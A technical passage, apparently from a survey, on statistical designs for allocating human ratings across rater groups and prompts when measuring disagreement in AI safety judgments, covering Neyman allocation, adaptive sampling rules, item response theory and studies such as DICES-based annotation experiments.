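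### Setting quotas from a pilot

The simplest adaptive plan adapts only once, after the pilot. The developer uses the estimated standard deviations in Neyman's formula to set quotas for a second and final stage. This works almost as well as using the true values if the pilot is large enough, but estimates from a small pilot may be so inaccurate that the plan does worse than one that ignores them.

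Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, worked out when this happens for two groups with normally distributed outcomes. With a pilot of 20 observations in total, the two-stage plan is worse than an even split whenever the ratio of the true standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 observations, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. The ratio in the 200-rating example is 1.67, which is outside both ranges, so the two-stage plan would beat an even split if the ratings were normally distributed. If group A flagged 20 per cent of prompts instead of 10, the ratio would be 1.25, and the plan would be worse than an even split with a pilot of 20.

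When dissent is rare, yes-or-no ratings are harder to divide well among groups than normally distributed ratings. Cai and Rafi found that the two-stage plan needs larger differences between groups, or larger pilots, when outcomes have high kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from a few extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, about 8 for a group in which 10 per cent dissent, and 48 for one in which 2 per cent dissent. Most small samples from the last group contain no dissent, and the occasional one that does makes the group look much more divided than it is.

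If a group's pilot ratings all agree, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no further ratings. Yamin proves that this possibility makes the worst-case expected variance infinite for every finite pilot. In simulations modelled on four field experiments, the two-stage rule with a pilot of 30 had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings. An even split was at most 0.84 per cent worse than the ideal when there were two groups to compare.

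To remedy this, Yamin computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. With yes-or-no answers, each standard deviation lies between 0 and 0.5. If the pilot data don't narrow this range, both midpoints are 0.25 and the rule splits the ratings evenly. As the intervals narrow, the allocation moves towards Neyman's. In the simulations, this rule's average loss never exceeded that of the no-information plan by more than 0.09 percentage points. With 500 pilot observations, it achieved 81 per cent of the possible gain when several groups shared a reference group. Yamin suggests using about n^(2/3) of the n total observations for the pilot, which is roughly 100 out of 1,000, or 34 out of 200.

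Finer groups make the problem worse. *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012) points out that dividing a population into more strata (groups) makes the variance within each one harder to learn. Five pilot ratings from each of the 30 intersections in DIVE would use up 150 of the developer's 200 ratings.

Tests on real human judgments are also discouraging. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed existing evaluations of AI systems, revealing only the labels each procedure had selected and counting the pilot labels against the budget. Their strata were sets of items with similar scores from an automatic judge, rather than groups of raters. They used a softened version of Neyman's formula, based on how far the pilot labels differed from the automatic scores.

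In eight tests on people's preferences between chatbot replies, the learned quotas never clearly beat proportional ones. When the researchers averaged all the labels within each stratum, the learned quotas' mean squared error ranged from about equal to that of proportional quotas to 60 per cent higher. The worst result was for the difference between one model's average scores against two families of opponents. On 19 question-answering systems, the learned quotas beat proportional ones on 14, but quotas computed in advance from the automatic scores beat the learned quotas on all 19. A compromise halfway between the learned and score-based quotas beat the score-based ones on 17 systems, but it helped in only one of the eight preference tests.

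### Updating after every rating

A rule can also re-estimate the standard deviations after each rating. The plug-in greedy rule puts the current estimates into the formula for the one-step reduction and takes the next rating from the group with the largest value. This procedure is optimal with the true standard deviations, but with estimates it can permanently stop asking a group whose variance it has underestimated, a failure called lock-in. Suppose the developer starts with five ratings from each group. Nobody in group A, the majority, flags the prompt, which happens 59 per cent of the time, and two people in group B do. Group A's estimated variance is 0, so the formula gives no reduction from asking it again. All of the remaining 190 ratings go to group B, and the developer concludes that about 5 per cent of the population would flag the prompt, when the true figure is 14 per cent.

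Upper-confidence-bound rules avoid it by giving each group the benefit of the doubt. MC-UCB, which Carpentier, Munos and Antos (2015), in *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling*, analysed, takes two ratings from every group and then repeatedly asks the group with the largest value of

(Wₕ/nₕ) × (sₕ + 2β/√nₕ),

where sₕ is the group's estimated standard deviation and β sets the size of the bonus. A group that looks unanimous still has a positive score, and the scores of the other groups fall as they collect ratings, so its turn comes round again. Carpentier and colleagues prove that the rule's error approaches the ideal as the budget grows. They also argue that a fixed pilot can't match it in both easy and hard cases, because the best pilot length depends on variances that nobody knows yet.

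The guarantee is not very informative for small studies. With the recommended β and a budget of 200 yes-or-no ratings, the bonus for a group that has already given 100 ratings is about 1, twice the largest standard deviation such ratings can have. The allocation would therefore depend mostly on the bonus and hardly at all on the data. A smaller β would make the data matter more, but the proof would no longer apply.

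*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) uses a similar rule, also to estimate an overall average, but adds a bonus to the variance in the one-step reduction. Aznag and colleagues' Variance-UCB can instead target the worst-estimated group. Their bounds are far tighter than earlier ones, some of which had constants in the hundreds of thousands. But for two groups with normally distributed ratings and the standard deviations of A and B, the leading term of the new bound at 200 ratings would still allow the worst variance to be 77 per cent above the ideal.

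*Clip-OGD* (Dai, Gradu and Harshaw, 2023) presents CLIP-OGD, a method for experiments with a treatment and a control. It adjusts a probability instead of picking a group outright. Applied to raters, it would take prompts one at a time and show each to a member of group B with probability P, or otherwise to a member of group A. P starts at one half. A flag from group B raises it, a flag from group A lowers it, and an answer of "not harmful" leaves it unchanged. The rule then clips P to a range around one half that widens as the study goes on. With the recommended settings and 200 ratings, the range is 0.32 to 0.68 at the tenth rating and 0.18 to 0.82 at the last. Without clipping, the first flag alone would push P above 1 or below 0.

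CLIP-OGD estimates the gap by inverse probability weighting, dividing each rating by the probability that it was collected. The variance of that estimate depends on the average squared rating rather than the spread around the mean, so the ideal number of ratings from group B rises from 125 to 138.

In a simulation based on an insurance experiment with small businesses in Egypt, CLIP-OGD needed about 4,000 participants to match an even split, after which it approached the ideal. A two-stage plan with a short pilot did about as well as an even split but remained well short of the ideal in large samples. When Dai and colleagues altered the data so that the first 100 participants responded differently from the rest, the two-stage plan did worse than an even split, while CLIP-OGD was hardly affected. A rating project could have the same problem if its pilot used atypical prompts.

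### TS-Neyman

TS-Neyman keeps the greedy rule's formula but replaces each estimated variance with a random draw from the values that are still plausible. This is Thompson sampling, a general method for making choices while still learning.

1. Collect at least two ratings from every group.
2. For each group, compute the sample variance s² of its n ratings so far.
3. For each group, draw a plausible variance, σ̃² = [ν₀s₀² + (n − 1)s²]/χ². Here s₀² is a prior guess at the variance, ν₀ is the weight of that guess, and χ² is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n − 1 degrees of freedom.
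4. Compute the sampled reduction Wₕ²σ̃²/[n(n + 1)], dividing by the cost of a rating if costs differ.
5. Collect one rating from the group with the largest value and return to the second step until the budget runs out.
6. Average the ratings within each group and weight the averages by population share.

In the same unlucky start, group A has no flags among five ratings and group B has two among five. The prior guess is 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no answer can have, and it has a weight of 2. The typical draw is then about 0.09 for group A and 0.32 for group B. Since A's population share is nine times as large, its sampled reduction is typically more than 20 times B's, and the next rating almost always goes to A. Further ratings from A soon include flags. If they had not, the draws for A would have shrunk towards zero and ratings would have moved to B.

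Morikawa and colleagues prove that the rule never permanently stops collecting ratings from a group and that each group's share of the ratings converges to its Neyman share. The proof assumes a fixed number of groups, independent ratings, some disagreement within every group and an immediate result after each rating. It therefore does not cover projects that send out ratings in large batches or give each rater 50 prompts in a row.

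### How far the plug-in rules fall behind

Morikawa and colleagues tested the rules on two synthetic populations. Each had five strata, the largest with half of the population and the smallest with 1 per cent. Budgets ranged from 100 to 2,000 observations. The outcome was a continuous score in one population and a yes-or-no error in the other, with error rates from 2 to 35 per cent.

They also ran a replay on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled for toxicity. They trained a classifier on the comments, split the test comments into five equal bins by the classifier's confidence, and estimated how often it was wrong. Because the strata were these bins rather than rater groups, the replay tests how well the rules work when variances are unknown, but not how well they measure disagreement between people.

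The table shows each rule's mean squared error as a multiple of the error under Neyman allocation with known variances. Each entry is the range across budgets. "Clipped gradient" adapts CLIP-OGD to more than two strata.

| Rule | Continuous score | Yes-or-no error | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1.36–1.42 | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Two-stage plug-in | 2.23–3.90 | 3.79–37.9 | 1.32–15.7 |
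| Plug-in greedy | 1.69–2.37 | 4.66–78.8 | 1.79–33.6 |
| Clipped gradient | 1.12–1.45 | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| TS-Neyman | 1.01–1.03 | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |

After their tiny pilots, the two plug-in rules did worse in every test than taking the same number of observations from each stratum. On CivilComments, their disadvantage grew with the budget. The greedy rule's error was 1.8 times the ideal with 100 labels, 17 times with 1,000 and 34 times with 2,000. The ideal error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the greedy rule's own error was almost as large with 2,000 labels as with 100. The extra 1,900 labels went mostly to strata that were already well estimated. With 2,000 labels, the greedy rule put an average of 1,506 into the bin where the classifier was least confident, while the ideal number was 703 and TS-Neyman put 695 there.

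A larger pilot can fix the greedy rule, at least when the outcomes are continuous. In a further test with normally distributed outcomes, the rule's error was 1.68 times the ideal after two pilot observations per stratum and equal to the ideal after five. With uniformly distributed outcomes, the error fell from 2.96 times the ideal to 1.02 times. Continuous outcomes are almost never identical, so even a small sample shows some variance. Five yes-or-no ratings are often all the same and so show no variance, and Morikawa and colleagues did not repeat the test with yes-or-no outcomes.

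TS-Neyman improves much less on a sensible fixed plan than on the plug-in rules. On CivilComments, its error was 7 to 14 per cent below that of equal allocation, which is nearly the same as proportional allocation there because the bins are the same size. The synthetic tests did not include proportional allocation, but the formulas above put it at about 1.18 times the ideal for the continuous score and 1.14 for the yes-or-no error. TS-Neyman therefore improves on proportional allocation by about 13 per cent for the continuous score, but gives no improvement for the yes-or-no error at its worst budget. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found a gain of similar size when it used a model proxy to predict the variances. The error was 84 per cent of that under simple random sampling, compared with 91 per cent for proportional allocation.

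*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses annotator groups and combines adaptive allocation with model predictions. In its experiments on synthetic data, adaptive allocation gave more precise estimates for the minority group than uniform sampling, but slightly less precise estimates for the majority. The advantage was largest when the minority was small, the budget was tight and the model made more errors about the minority.

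Morikawa and colleagues warn that a rule designed to estimate one average can leave small groups with few ratings, even when those groups matter for fairness or safety, and they recommend a minimum number of ratings for each group. In the 200-rating example, TS-Neyman would take only 31 ratings from group B even if it worked perfectly, and the standard error of the gap would be 9.3 points. Removing the population shares from the fourth step would raise group B's target to 125 ratings, but the benchmarks did not include that version.

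## Adaptive testing applied to raters and prompts

Neyman allocation and its adaptive versions treat the members of a rater group as interchangeable, but a rater's earlier answers often make the next one easy to guess. Someone who flags nearly every mild prompt will almost certainly flag an extreme one, so the developer learns little by paying for that rating. Educational testers have avoided this waste since the 1980s with computerized adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each question based on the test taker's answers so far.

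### How an adaptive test picks questions

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a family of models in which a person's answers depend on a latent trait, such as mathematical ability, that nobody can observe directly. In the common two-parameter model, a person with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1/[1 + exp(−a(θ − b))].

This gives an S-shaped item response curve when plotted against θ. The difficulty b is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination a determines how steeply the curve rises. Testers estimate a and b in advance by giving every question to a large calibration sample.

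Fisher information measures how much one answer should narrow down an unknown quantity. For ability θ, it equals a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the person has an even chance of success. Information adds up over questions, and the variance of the estimate of θ is roughly 1 divided by the total. The computer therefore estimates θ, presents the unused question with the most information at that estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

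Montgomery and Cutler (2013), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Public Opinion Surveys*, applied the method to survey questions about political knowledge. Their slightly different selection rule picks the question expected to leave the least variance in θ, but it also favours steep questions with a difficulty near the current estimate. After calibrating 64 questions on 810 people, they recruited 820 others. About half began with ten fixed questions, and the rest began with ten chosen adaptively. Everyone then answered the remaining questions, so the researchers could compare each person's ten-question score with their score from the full set.

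Six adaptive questions estimated people's positions more accurately than ten fixed ones, and the improvement was largest for people at the extremes. With five questions, the fixed set put 21 per cent of respondents in the highest or lowest category, compared with 5 per cent for the adaptive set. A fixed set always contains questions that are too easy or too hard for some people. In one simulated case, two of the five fixed questions were so hard for a respondent slightly below average that the answers added almost no information about that respondent's position.

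AI systems can also take adaptive tests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, chose safety prompts for each language model according to its earlier responses. This cut the cost by at least 80 per cent on benchmarks where a shorter test could closely reproduce the full ranking of models.

### Choosing raters instead of questions

For ratings, θ can stand for a rater's strictness and P for the chance that the rater flags a prompt. Then b is the strictness at which half of raters would flag the prompt. A blatantly harmful prompt has a low b because even lenient raters flag it, while a mild prompt has a high b. Suppose strictness is normally distributed in the population, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

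If a = 1.5 and the rater's strictness equals b, then P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. If the strictness is two units from b, P is 0.95 or 0.05, and the information falls to 2.25 × 0.045 = 0.10.

| Distance between θ and b | Chance of the likelier answer | Information from one rating | Ratings needed to equal one at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
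| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 23 |

An adaptive test uses questions with known properties to measure a person, whereas a study of disagreement uses raters to measure prompts. The same formula applies to both tasks because P depends only on the difference between θ and b, which means that one rating gives as much information about b as about θ. For each prompt, the study should therefore use raters whose strictness is close to the prompt's estimated b.

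In the ideal case, choosing raters whose strictness matches the prompt saves many ratings. Averaging the curve over everyone's strictness gives the share of the population that would flag the prompt, which is about 10 per cent when b = 2 and a = 1.5. Twenty randomly chosen raters would estimate that share with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. Twenty raters with a strictness of exactly 2 would estimate b with a standard error of 0.30, which corresponds to 3.2 points for the share. Reaching that precision with randomly chosen raters would take about 85 ratings. For a prompt that divides people evenly, the same calculation shows that matched raters would halve the number of ratings needed.

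These figures assume that the researcher already knows a, every rater's strictness, and the distribution of strictness in the population. They also depend heavily on the curve, because only about 2 per cent of people have a strictness of 2 or more, and the estimate for everyone else is extrapolated from some of these strictest raters. Montgomery and Cutler recommend adaptive testing only to researchers who want to place people on a scale, not to those interested in the answers to particular questions. Researchers studying disagreement are mainly interested in the answers to particular prompts, so the recommendation does not cover them.

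The matched raters also provide no information about the curve's slope, a, because one rating's information about a is (θ − b)²P(1 − P), which is zero when θ equals b. When both a and b are unknown, the best plan by the D-optimality criterion takes half of the raters from b − 1.54/a and half from b + 1.54/a, as van der Linden and Ren (2015) explain in *Optimal Bayesian Adaptive Design for Test-Item Calibration*. At these points, 18 and 82 per cent of raters would flag the prompt. With a = 1.5, the points lie about one unit on either side of b.

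The slope shows whether strictness divides raters. If a is near zero, lenient and strict raters are equally likely to flag the prompt, and the disagreement must come from something else. The prompt may be ambiguous, or people at both ends of the scale may object to it for opposite reasons. A curve that only rises cannot represent the second pattern, which *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) addresses in measuring latent traits. On a political scale, for instance, people at both ends might flag an even-handed answer about immigration that people in the middle find acceptable.

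Graded scores need several thresholds instead of a single b. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on fact-checking long answers to veterinary questions, uses a many-facet Rasch model to estimate the points at which each annotator moves from one score to the next. The model puts the potential harm of each claim and the severity of each annotator on one scale. Mishra and colleagues add that raters differ in how well their scores track the severity of a violation, and they relate this to discrimination. On that view, raters as well as prompts may need a slope.

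### Calibrating new items during a test

Testing companies also have to measure the new questions they add to a test. Earlier designs selected suitable test takers for each new question, which required a pool of people whose abilities were already known. One of these designs also relied on people returning later to answer more questions. Van der Linden and Ren instead select new questions for whoever is taking the test.

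1. The test taker answers 25 calibrated questions, which the computer chooses adaptively.
2. For each new question, the computer calculates how much information this person's answer should add about the question's parameters.
3. The test taker answers the three new questions with the highest values. In practice, testers would hide them among the ordinary questions near the end, so that people take them seriously.
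4. Each time another 50 people have answered a new question, the computer updates its estimated parameters.

The calculation in the second step averages over the remaining uncertainty about both the person and the question, so it does not treat early estimates as exact. The plug-in versions of Neyman allocation failed because they treated those estimates as exact.

Van der Linden and Ren simulated the calibration of 50 new questions. When a question could leave the pool as soon as its estimates were precise enough, their best design finished all but the last four or five questions much sooner than random assignment did. The advantage nearly disappeared when every question had to collect 1,000 answers. The average standard deviation for question difficulty (b) was then 0.082 with the adaptive design and 0.086 with random assignment. For discrimination (a), random assignment was slightly better,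 at 0.081 compared with 0.084.

In that second test, the adaptive design tended to assign the same three questions until they were complete, then the next three. Most people would therefore have seen the same new questions whatever their ability, which probably explains why choosing people improved precision so little. Some questions were ready earlier, but the whole set took just as many answers.

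A rating project could copy this design by starting each rater on already calibrated prompts. Ten well-matched prompts with a = 1.5 would measure a rater's strictness with a standard error of 0.42, and 25 would reduce it to 0.27. But raters in DIVE judged only about 50 image pairs each. If half of these went to measuring strictness, the project would lose the whole saving on evenly divided prompts and nearly a third of the saving on prompts that 10 per cent of people flag. The approach makes more sense for a standing panel, because its members keep rating new prompts after the project has measured their strictness once.

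### AdaCrowd

Yang, Li and Pedrycz (2025), in *Adaptive Deep Learning from Crowds*, applied adaptive testing to image labelling with a method called AdaCrowd. It treats workers as students and images as questions, without prior calibration. A neural network predicts each image's label, and a matrix for each worker describes which labels that worker tends to confuse. AdaCrowd finds the images for which the worker's predicted answer is most uncertain and, among these, picks the one that best balances the categories covered so far. It then retrains the network and the matrices with the new answer.

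Yang and colleagues tested AdaCrowd by replaying an existing dataset in which 59 workers had labelled 1,000 photographs of scenes such as streets and forests. With one training method, a network trained on the labels AdaCrowd chose was 86.1 per cent accurate on new images, compared with 83.2 per cent for randomly chosen labels and 86.5 per cent for all the labels. With three other training methods, AdaCrowd beat random choice by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. Three simpler adaptive rules did worse than random choice with all four training methods, in one case by nearly 12 points.

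AdaCrowd assumes that every image has one true label, so it counts a worker's departures from that label as errors. This is reasonable for a photograph of a forest. If AdaCrowd were applied to harm ratings, it would record a group's consistent objection to a kind of joke as a habit of confusing "acceptable" with "harmful", and the network would learn to discount the objection.

### When a prompt works differently for different groups

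The calculations for choosing raters gave each prompt a single b, which assumes that equally strict raters have the same chance of flagging it, whichever groups they belong to. Psychologists call violations of this assumption differential item functioning. The review *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) distinguishes it from a real difference in the trait, here strictness. A group that flags more of everything may just be stricter. Differential functioning means that members of a group flag a particular prompt more or less often than equally strict outsiders do.

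*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial identity. Test designers usually investigate items that work differently across groups as possible flaws, but in a study of value disagreement, that difference may be the main finding.

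The model can represent such a difference by giving each group its own b. Suppose that group A is 90 per cent of the population and group B is 10 per cent, and that strictness has the same distribution in both. For one prompt, a is 1.5 in both groups, but b is 2 in group A and 0 in group B. About 10 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B would flag the prompt, the same rates as in the 200-rating example.

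Suppose an adaptive rule uses one value of b for both groups. After a pilot estimates b at about 2, the rule selects raters with a strictness of about 2. If it picks 20 without regard to group, about 18 will come from group A and two from group B. Half of the 18 will flag the prompt, and both raters from group B almost certainly will too. That makes 11 flags where the model predicts 10, a difference small enough to attribute to chance. The estimate of b settles at about 1.87, which implies that 11 per cent of each group would flag the prompt.

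More ratings of this kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. It would take ratings from members of group B with ordinary strictness to expose the mistake. A group B member with a strictness of 0 has a 50 per cent chance of flagging the prompt, but the model's estimate is 6 per cent. Under the model, that person's rating is also worth only 0.12 units of information, compared with 0.56 for a well-matched rater, so the rule won't select that person while better-matched raters are available. Choosing b at random from its plausible values, as TS-Neyman does with variances, would help only briefly, because the plausible values all converge on 1.87.

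A small random sample from each group would reveal the problem. About five of ten random members of group B would flag the prompt, while the model predicts about one. Wallin and Huang describe a family of similar tests. The analyst fits one model to everyone and compares the groups' average residuals (the differences between actual and predicted answers). This doesn't require a separate b for each group, but it does require ratings from people whom the adaptive rule would have skipped.

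### Separating strict groups from unusual prompts

Even with plenty of ratings, the data may not show whether a group is stricter in general or objects to particular prompts. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, which could be prompts. Members of a group have the same log-odds of flagging the first three as equally strict outsiders, but higher log-odds for the fourth (by 0.6) and fifth (by 0.8). If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth prompt works the same way for everyone, the model still predicts exactly the same ratings, but its estimate of the group's average strictness rises by 0.8 units. Members of the group then appear unusually tolerant of the first four prompts, by 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2.

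To choose between them, the analyst needs an assumption from outside the data. The analyst can name anchor items, which they believe work alike for all groups, or choose the version with the smallest sum of absolute differences. In the example, the second method recovers the original, with a sum of 1.4 rather than 2.6, but it can fail when most of the prompts work differently for the group. That could easily happen if a developer collected the prompts because they are contentious.

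The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to explain the gap between the groups' flag rates. A developer could change a chatbot in very different ways depending on whether one group is stricter about everything or objects to jokes about religion. Researchers who only want to measure the gap can ignore the ambiguity, since both versions give the same rates.

### What richer models cost

The most direct remedy is to give each group its own b, which working tests already do. In *Modeling differential item functioning with group-specific item parameters*, Makransky and Glas (2013) applied this method to an adaptive test that employers used internationally, in which some questions worked differently across languages. They warn that a shared b can bias comparisons within a group as well as between groups, because people taking an adaptive test answer different questions.

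The drawback is that each group's b must be estimated from that group's own ratings. Twenty perfectly matched ratings give one b a standard error of 0.30, so estimating a separate b for each of DIVE's 30 intersections at that precision would take 600 ratings per prompt. Detecting smaller differences takes more ratings. If b differs by half a unit between two groups, one might flag a prompt 50 per cent of the time and the other 37 per cent. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 0.25 would take about 57 well-matched ratings from each group, or about 110 random ones.

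Partial pooling reduces the number of ratings needed from each group by also using ratings from other groups. In one model that Wallin and Huang describe, an intersection's parameter is the sum of the general effects of traits such as age and gender, plus a deviation specific to that intersection. The model shrinks each deviation towards zero, most strongly where there are few ratings. Suppose deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 and one intersection's true deviation is 1. Its estimated deviation would average only 0.41 with five well-matched ratings and 0.81 with 30. An adaptive rule that relied on the shrunken estimates could easily treat the intersection as much like the others and stop collecting ratings for it.

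A multidimensional model scores each rater on several kinds of strictness, such as strictness about sexual content and about insults to religion. If two groups are equally strict overall but differ on religion, a prompt that mocks a prophet will appear to work differently for them under a single strictness score. Once the model includes strictness about religion, the same curve may fit both groups. Wallin and Huang warn that leaving out a relevant dimension can create apparent differential functioning in this way.

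However, the project must now measure each rater on every dimension. At ten calibrated prompts per dimension, three dimensions would use 30 of the 50 judgments a DIVE rater made. The new prompts also need more ratings, because with two dimensions each prompt has two slopes and an intercept to estimate. The project can't separate the two slopes using only raters who are strict about everything or lenient about everything. It also needs people who are strict about religion but relaxed about sex, and the reverse, and these may be rare.

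The relevant groups may not match any recorded attribute. Mixture models infer groups from the answers, and Wallin and Huang cite research in which the inferred groups corresponded only weakly to the recorded ones. But small groups provide little data for estimating their parameters, and fitting can produce different groups from different starting points. A mixture may also fit better than a single normal distribution just because strictness is not normally distributed, even if every prompt works the same way for everyone.

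## Matching rater groups to prompts after a pilot

Item response models need many ratings from each group to detect when a prompt works differently for different people. Two 2024 methods chose raters by content without such a model. Diversity-aware annotation used a pilot to find the group most sensitive to each type of content, then sent later content of that type mainly to that group. Annotator-Centric Active Learning chose raters by comparing what they had already seen and how they had answered.

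### Diversity-aware annotation

Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, wanted safety reviews to miss as few unsafe conversations as possible. They tested their method by replaying ratings from DICES-350, a dataset in which every rater judged all 350 chatbot conversations. Each conversation has one to four of 25 harm labels, such as "racial", "political" or "religious".

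1. Take 50 conversations as a pilot, with the ratings of all 120 raters.
2. For each harm type, find the demographic group that most often called the pilot conversations unsafe.
3. For each of the other 300 conversations, draw five raters, at least three of them from the group chosen for its harm type and the rest at random. If the pilot contained no conversation of that type, draw all five at random.
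4. Mark the conversation as unsafe if any of the five raters flagged it.

The researchers ran the method 1,000 times with different pilot conversations and compared it with drawing all five raters at random. They counted a conversation as truly unsafe if at least 10 per cent of the whole pool had flagged it. Recall, the share of truly unsafe conversations that the five raters caught, averaged 83.0 per cent with the method and 79.5 per cent without it. It improved in 84.6 per cent of the runs, and in an average run the method caught about ten more of the roughly 277 unsafe conversations. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that were truly unsafe, was 96.3 per cent with the method and 96.5 per cent without it. With a threshold of 15 per cent of the pool, the gain in recall was similar, from 83.9 to 87.1 per cent.

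The precision figures mean little, because 92 per cent of the conversations counted as unsafe. A developer could label every conversation unsafe without collecting any ratings, and would get perfect recall and 92 per cent precision. Careless raters may have contributed to that high proportion, since twelve flags were enough to make a conversation count as unsafe. The pool had 120 of the original 123 raters, so it must include at least 16 of the 19 who were excluded from DICES-350 for low-quality work.

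It is also unclear how much of the gain came from matching groups to harm types. Some groups may be stricter about everything, in which case always oversampling the strictest group would work as well. Parrish and colleagues did not test this, because they compared their method only with random assignment. The pilot also had few examples of most harm types. Eighteen of the 25 labels apply to fewer than 5 per cent of conversations, so 50 conversations would contain fewer than 2.5 examples of each on average, and one odd conversation could easily make a group look the most sensitive. The same individuals rated the pilot and the later conversations, so a few strict people could make their group look sensitive in the pilot and then supply the extra flags afterwards. A project that recruited new members of the group might gain less.

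### When a pilot pays for itself

Parrish and colleagues point out that their method used 7,500 ratings, about 18 per cent of the 42,000 in the full dataset, but 6,000 of those went to the pilot. The random baseline, which the method beat by 3.5 points, used only 1,500 ratings, a fifth as many. The method therefore used about 600 extra ratings for each additional unsafe conversation, although the pilot also produced detailed ratings of its own 50 conversations.

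With 7,500 ratings, the baseline could have had 25 random raters for each of the 300 conversations. If a share p of the pool flags a conversation, the probability that K random raters all miss it is about (1 − p)ᴷ. For a truly unsafe conversation, p is at least 0.1, so 25 raters would all miss it at most about 7 per cent of the time. Recall would therefore be at least about 93 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the method. With so many raters, the any-flag rule would mark almost every conversation as unsafe, but on this benchmark that would lower precision only slightly.

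The baseline would need seven random raters per conversation, far fewer than 25, to match the method, or 2,100 ratings in total. With five raters, it missed 20.5 per cent of unsafe conversations. Since none of these conversations has a p below 0.1, the miss rate must fall to 17 per cent or less with seven.

A pilot uses the same number of ratings however many prompts follow, so it makes more sense when the developer has many more prompts to rate. The same calculation implies that choosing the group saved about 0.6 to 1.8 ratings per conversation, so a pilot of 6,000 ratings would save as many ratings as it used after 3,400 to 10,000 further conversations. A pilot with 30 raters per conversation instead of 120 would reach that point after a quarter as many conversations if it picked the groups equally well, but the study did not test a smaller pilot. The harm types and the groups' sensitivities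 would also have to stay much the same throughout. Parrish and colleagues propose updating the choice of groups after each round, but their simulation did not include this.

### Finding problems and measuring opinion

Oversampling a sensitive group helps find problems but inflates the measured level of concern. In the 200-rating example, the flag rate is 10 per cent in group A, 50 per cent in the small group B and 14 per cent overall. At those rates, a panel of five random raters has a 53 per cent chance of including at least one who flags the prompt. A panel of three raters from group B and two random raters has a 91 per cent chance, but on average 36 per cent of its raters flag the prompt, two and a half times the true share.

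The researcher can correct the average by weighting each group by its share of the population, or by inverse probability weighting. For a single prompt, the correction makes the estimate less precise. The two random raters usually both come from group A, and they then have to represent 90 per cent of the population. In that case the corrected share has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, compared with 16 for five random raters. The loss of precision matters less for averages over many prompts. The chosen group's pilot rate is also likely to be an overestimate, because the rule picked the group with the highest of several noisy rates.

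The group most sensitive to the content may also not be the group it concerns. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) matched raters to posts without a pilot. For each of 6,822 posts about one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or Asian people, three raters from the group and three from outside it judged whether the post would be toxic to the group. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise. If a fifth of people find a post toxic, the majority votes of two random panels of three will differ 19 per cent of the time.

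But chance probably doesn't explain the direction of the differences. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. A rule that assigns posts to the most sensitive group might therefore send posts about women mostly to men. This would produce more flags, but a developer who wanted to know what women object to would have paid mostly for men's ratings.

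### Annotator-Centric Active Learning

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, chose a rater for each item individually and made no use of demographic groups. Their aim was to train a small language model to predict the distribution of ratings. In each round, the procedure picks a batch of items, either at random or because the model is uncertain about them. It then picks one rater for each item, adds the new ratings to the training data and retrains the model. The researchers compared four rules for picking the rater:

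- Random takes any available rater.
- Label Minority finds the answer that is rarest in the data so far, and takes the rater who has given that answer most often.
- Semantic Diversity takes the rater whose earlier items were least similar in meaning to the new one.
- Representation Diversity summarises each rater by the items they have judged and the answers they gave, and takes the rater who is least like the others available for the item.

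Label Minority and Representation Diversity aim to select unusual raters, in keeping with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society does its best for its worst-off members. To test these methods, van der Meer and colleagues measured two distances, both of which are 0 for a perfect match. Average distance compares the model's predicted distribution for each item with the distribution of all its ratings. Worst-off distance compares the predictions with each rater's own answers and averages the results for the 10% of raters the model fits worst.

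The table shows results on a larger set of DICES conversations, with 172 raters and about 73 ratings per conversation. Savings are relative to training on every rating.

| Raters chosen | Ratings saved | Average distance | Worst-off distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Label Minority | 32.7% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Semantic Diversity | 35.5% | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| Representation Diversity | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.370 |
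| All raters of each chosen conversation | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.425 |
| Full training data | – | 0.105 | 0.479 |

Choosing raters at random already saves 36.8 per cent, so nearly all of the saving comes from collecting one rating at a time instead of 73. The highest saving on DICES, 38.2 per cent, came from combining Semantic Diversity with picking uncertain conversations. But each round covered all 792 training conversations, so there were none to pick between. The difference between 35.5 and 38.2 per cent must therefore be due to chance or to the order of the conversations, and it is larger than Semantic Diversity's advantage over random raters.

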